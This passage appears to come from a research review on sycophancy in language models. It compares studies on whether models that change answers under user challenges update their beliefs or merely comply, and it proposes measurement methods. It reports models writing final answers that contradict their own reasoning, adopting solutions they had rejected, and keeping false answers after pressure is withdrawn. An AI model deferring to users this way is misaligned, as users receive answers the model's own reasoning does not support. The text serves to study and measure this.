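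Yao and colleagues conclude that a model is complying, not updating on evidence, when its response is unrelated to how firmly it held its answer. This is plausible, but changed answers alone can't establish it. A model that adopted the user's credence, as under Jeffrey's rule, would also end with the same answer however firmly it had held its first one. So would a model that multiplied its odds by a factor large enough to reverse even its firmest answers. The same sentence had little effect when it came with the question, which makes compliance more likely. The claim may be slightly stronger evidence as a reply, but hardly strong enough to explain the difference.

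Bare challenges provide similar evidence. After "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers, while the assistants gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that a challenge with no preferred answer works through different attention heads, the components that move information between words, from those that respond to a stated opinion. This gives little reason to treat the two kinds of message as stronger and weaker forms of the same influence, though it does not prove that one of them changes the answer without changing the belief.

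### Right reasoning, wrong answer

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so we can look for a belief in the reasoning as well as in the answer. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave such models eight challenges in a row, in random order. The challenges ranged from "Are you sure?" to an appeal to expertise, and two suggested a wrong answer. In one conversation about where tonsillar tissue is found, Qwen3-32B responded to "Are you sure?" with reasoning that returned to the correct option, C, but then told the user the answer was D.

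In some conversations the reasoning stayed correct through all eight challenges while the answer changed. To measure how common the split was, Li and colleagues took the first wrong answer in each conversation that had begun with a right one, and used Qwen3-32B itself, in a separate prompt that contained only the reasoning, to judge which option the reasoning had reached:

| Questions and mode of Qwen3-32B | First flips | Reasoning still reached the correct answer |
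|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, with reasoning | 67 | 50.7% |
| General knowledge, reasoning switched off | 179 | 12.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, with reasoning | 40 | 50.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning switched off | 82 | 14.6% |

For about half of the flips with reasoning, the text gives no sign that the model had changed its mind. The experimenters also stopped the model after its reasoning and read the probabilities of the option letters. In a sample of 80 such cases, the correct letter still had an average probability of 0.82, although the model had gone on to write a different one.

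These cases are a minority of conversations, because reasoning made flips much rarer. On the general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B gave up 12.0% of its answers with reasoning and 30.1% without. Some of the reasoning was also less conclusive than its label suggests. When GPT-4o read 100 of these traces, it agreed with the label on the conclusion in 86 and found no clear conclusion in 13.

Chance may account for some of the rest. If a model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.82 and samples its reply, it will write another letter 18% of the time, and the analysis selects exactly those replies. But chance would not explain why the failures were concentrated in the challenges that named a wrong answer. The user's suggestion seems to have affected the final reply more than it affected the reasoning, as we would expect if the model were going along with the user.

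Results from two other models gave mixed support, on much smaller samples. GPT-OSS-20B, which also reasons in a separate channel, showed the split in 9 of 17 flips on MMLU-Pro. Gemma 4 31B, which had to reason within its visible reply, showed it in 2 of 9 flips.

### Adopting an answer the model has rejected

Kawada and Kellis found a similar split without any social pressure. They gave twelve models logic puzzles, each with a proposed solution that broke at least one of the puzzle's conditions. When asked in a separate trial whether the proposed solution was valid, with room to work through it, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of the invalid solutions. When asked to solve the puzzles with the same solutions shown, the models repeated 93% to 100% of the rejected solutions as their own answers. Qwen3-32B, which had rejected every invalid solution, gave all of them as its answers.

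Most of the models may have given their answers without believing them to be false, though they were able to find out that the solution was invalid. They wrote out their working when they checked solutions but not when they answered, and when they had to judge a solution in one word, ten of the twelve did no better than chance. The puzzles are also hard to solve but easy to check. Ministral 3B solved only 2.6% of them unaided, so it usually had no correct solution of its own to give instead.

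Letting models write more before answering helped only if they did so. On science problems, the models could write up to 4,096 tokens before answering, but ten of the twelve wrote a median of 33 or fewer. Gemma 4 31B was the exception, adopting 93% of the wrong answers when it had to reply at once, 45% in the third of its replies with the least working, and 21% in the third with the most. Its credence seems to have depended on how much it had worked out, which is a problem for any experiment that measures credence in one format and collects answers in another.

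Asking the model afterwards what it thought does not show whether its belief changed. In 60 arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis showed Llama 3.1 8B a wrong number and asked whether that number was correct, both before and after the model answered. Beforehand, it called the number correct 58 times. It then gave the number as its answer 28 times and afterwards called it correct 29 times. When the experimenters altered the model's internal state so that it never gave the number, its earlier verdicts were the same, but it afterwards called the number incorrect all 60 times. The later verdicts followed the answer even when the experimenters had changed it.

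### What remains when the pressure stops

If a model is only humouring a user, it should return to its original answer once the user stops insisting. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested this with seven open models and two sets of 500 questions. The user argued for a wrong answer with growing insistence, then asked the model to ignore the earlier pressure and answer from factual knowledge. Some of the average probabilities of that wrong answer were:

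| Model and questions | No pressure | After pressure | After the request to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, common misconceptions | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, common misconceptions | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

An explicit retraction ("I was wrong earlier") worked no better, restoring the original probabilities in only 2 of the 14 combinations of model and question set. This is hard to explain as politeness, since it would be polite to drop a claim the user has withdrawn. A Bayesian would also return to the original probabilities, as in the earlier example, where the model's credence in A returned to 0.8 after the user admitted to having guessed.

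The false answer may have persisted because the conversation also contained the model's own replies endorsing it, and Shnaidman could not separate their influence from the user's. When the options changed places, the models chose the same false answer under its new letter, so they were not just favoring a letter. They also still responded to evidence. Adding a block of trusted evidence drawn from the answer key, with the whole argument left in place, raised average accuracy from 36.8% to 92.9%.

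Deleting the turns containing the pressure restored the original probabilities in all 14 combinations. This result was almost guaranteed, because a conversation does not change a model's weights, and it does not show that the model believed the right answer all along. A person who hears false testimony and then forgets it would also return to their earlier belief, even though the testimony had changed their mind.

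The same caution applies to the flips in *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026), which tested whether models recover after accepting a false answer. The researchers used questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings. They had a user press a false answer for up to four turns, saved the conversation when the model first accepted it, and then asked again in separate branches from that point. Llama 3.2 3B and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 accepted the false answer at similar rates, 95.8% and 92.5%. But when asked again in the same conversation, the Llama model gave the right answer in only 24 of 300 cases, while the DeepSeek model did so in all 62. This difference can't be seen from the flip rates alone. The DeepSeek model seems to have conceded only temporarily.

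In a follow-up with tighter controls, Dutta and colleagues put the same final request to Llama 3.2 3B after different versions of 46 saved conversations:

| What the conversation still contained | Correct answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Everything | 16 |
| Only the first question and the model's correct answer | 32 |
| Only the first question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| Nothing | 41 |

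The gap between 16 and 42 shows that the model could still give the right answer in another context. The corresponding differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were too small to distinguish from chance. A model that fails to recover does not necessarily still hold the false belief. In an earlier run of 126 conversations across five models, 58 of the replies given with the full history were not correct, but only 20 of those endorsed the false answer, while 36 hedged or declined to answer. Dutta and colleagues make no claim about what the models store internally.

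They also tried treating the answer from a fresh conversation as the model's real opinion. Whenever a model reversed its answer, their procedure asked the question again in two fresh conversations and kept the result only if both agreed. This removed the 2 false answers that had persisted in 200 cases. But on a separate set of 200 conversations in which the user's correction was right, it cut correct final answers from 163 to none, because the fresh conversations left out good evidence as well as bad.

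### Measurements that a coherence test can use

Answers track something like belief. They respond to the quality of a source, they hardly depend on whether the user will read them, and the shift behind them can last after the user stops insisting. But the same model can reason to one answer and write another, or accept a solution that it rejects when it checks. No single credence governs every output of these models, so a coherence test has to choose one way to measure credence and keep to it. The result then applies to the model's behaviour in that format.

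Experimenters need to record the model's log-odds before and after each message, not just whether its answer changed. Suppose a user claims B when the model gives A a probability of 0.8 on one question and 0.99 on another. Under likelihood-ratio updating, a claim that multiplies the odds of B by 9 lowers these probabilities to 0.31 and 0.92. Under Jeffrey conditioning, a claim that sets the model's credence in B to 0.9 lowers both to 0.10. Both rules predict a changed answer on the first question, but they predict different final probabilities. Because a claim's effect can depend on how strongly the model favored A beforehand, claims should be compared on questions where that initial preference is equally strong. Each claim also needs a control message that mentions B without asserting it, since any shift the control produces is not a response to testimony.

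For models that answer immediately, the probabilities of the option letters are a reasonable measure. Yao and colleagues let their models continue writing and found that the written letter matched the most probable one at least 98.5% of the time in almost every test. For reasoning models, measuring these probabilities only once, after the reasoning, is misleading. If a model concludes A in half of its attempts and B in the other half, it may give its conclusion a probability of 0.95 each time, although it is undecided overall. Experimenters should instead generate the whole reply many times and count the answers. If they also ask the model to state its confidence, they should do so in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the answer and the stated confidence can't influence each other.

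Reading a model's internal state may not reveal the credence behind its answer, because the state can contain information that the model doesn't use to answer. Kawada and Kellis could detect inside Llama 3.1 8B whether a proposed number had the right last digit, but changing that internal signal barely changed the model's answers. Changing the corresponding signal in Gemma 4 E4B did affect its answers.

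Overconfidence is less of a problem when testing for order effects than when measuring the size of an update. If a readout triples all of a model's log-odds, it triples the apparent strength of every message, so comparing that strength with a source's stated accuracy gives the wrong result. But equal final credences stay equal, and the prior weight does not change.

Both rules require a new credence to carry over to the model's other beliefs, and none of these measurements shows whether it does. The arithmetic problem 4 × 28 + 15 could test this. A model that has come to believe the answer is 137 should also become more confident that 4 × 28 is 122. If it still gives 112 with the same confidence in the same conversation, the message has changed its answer to one question without changing the beliefs that the answer depends on.
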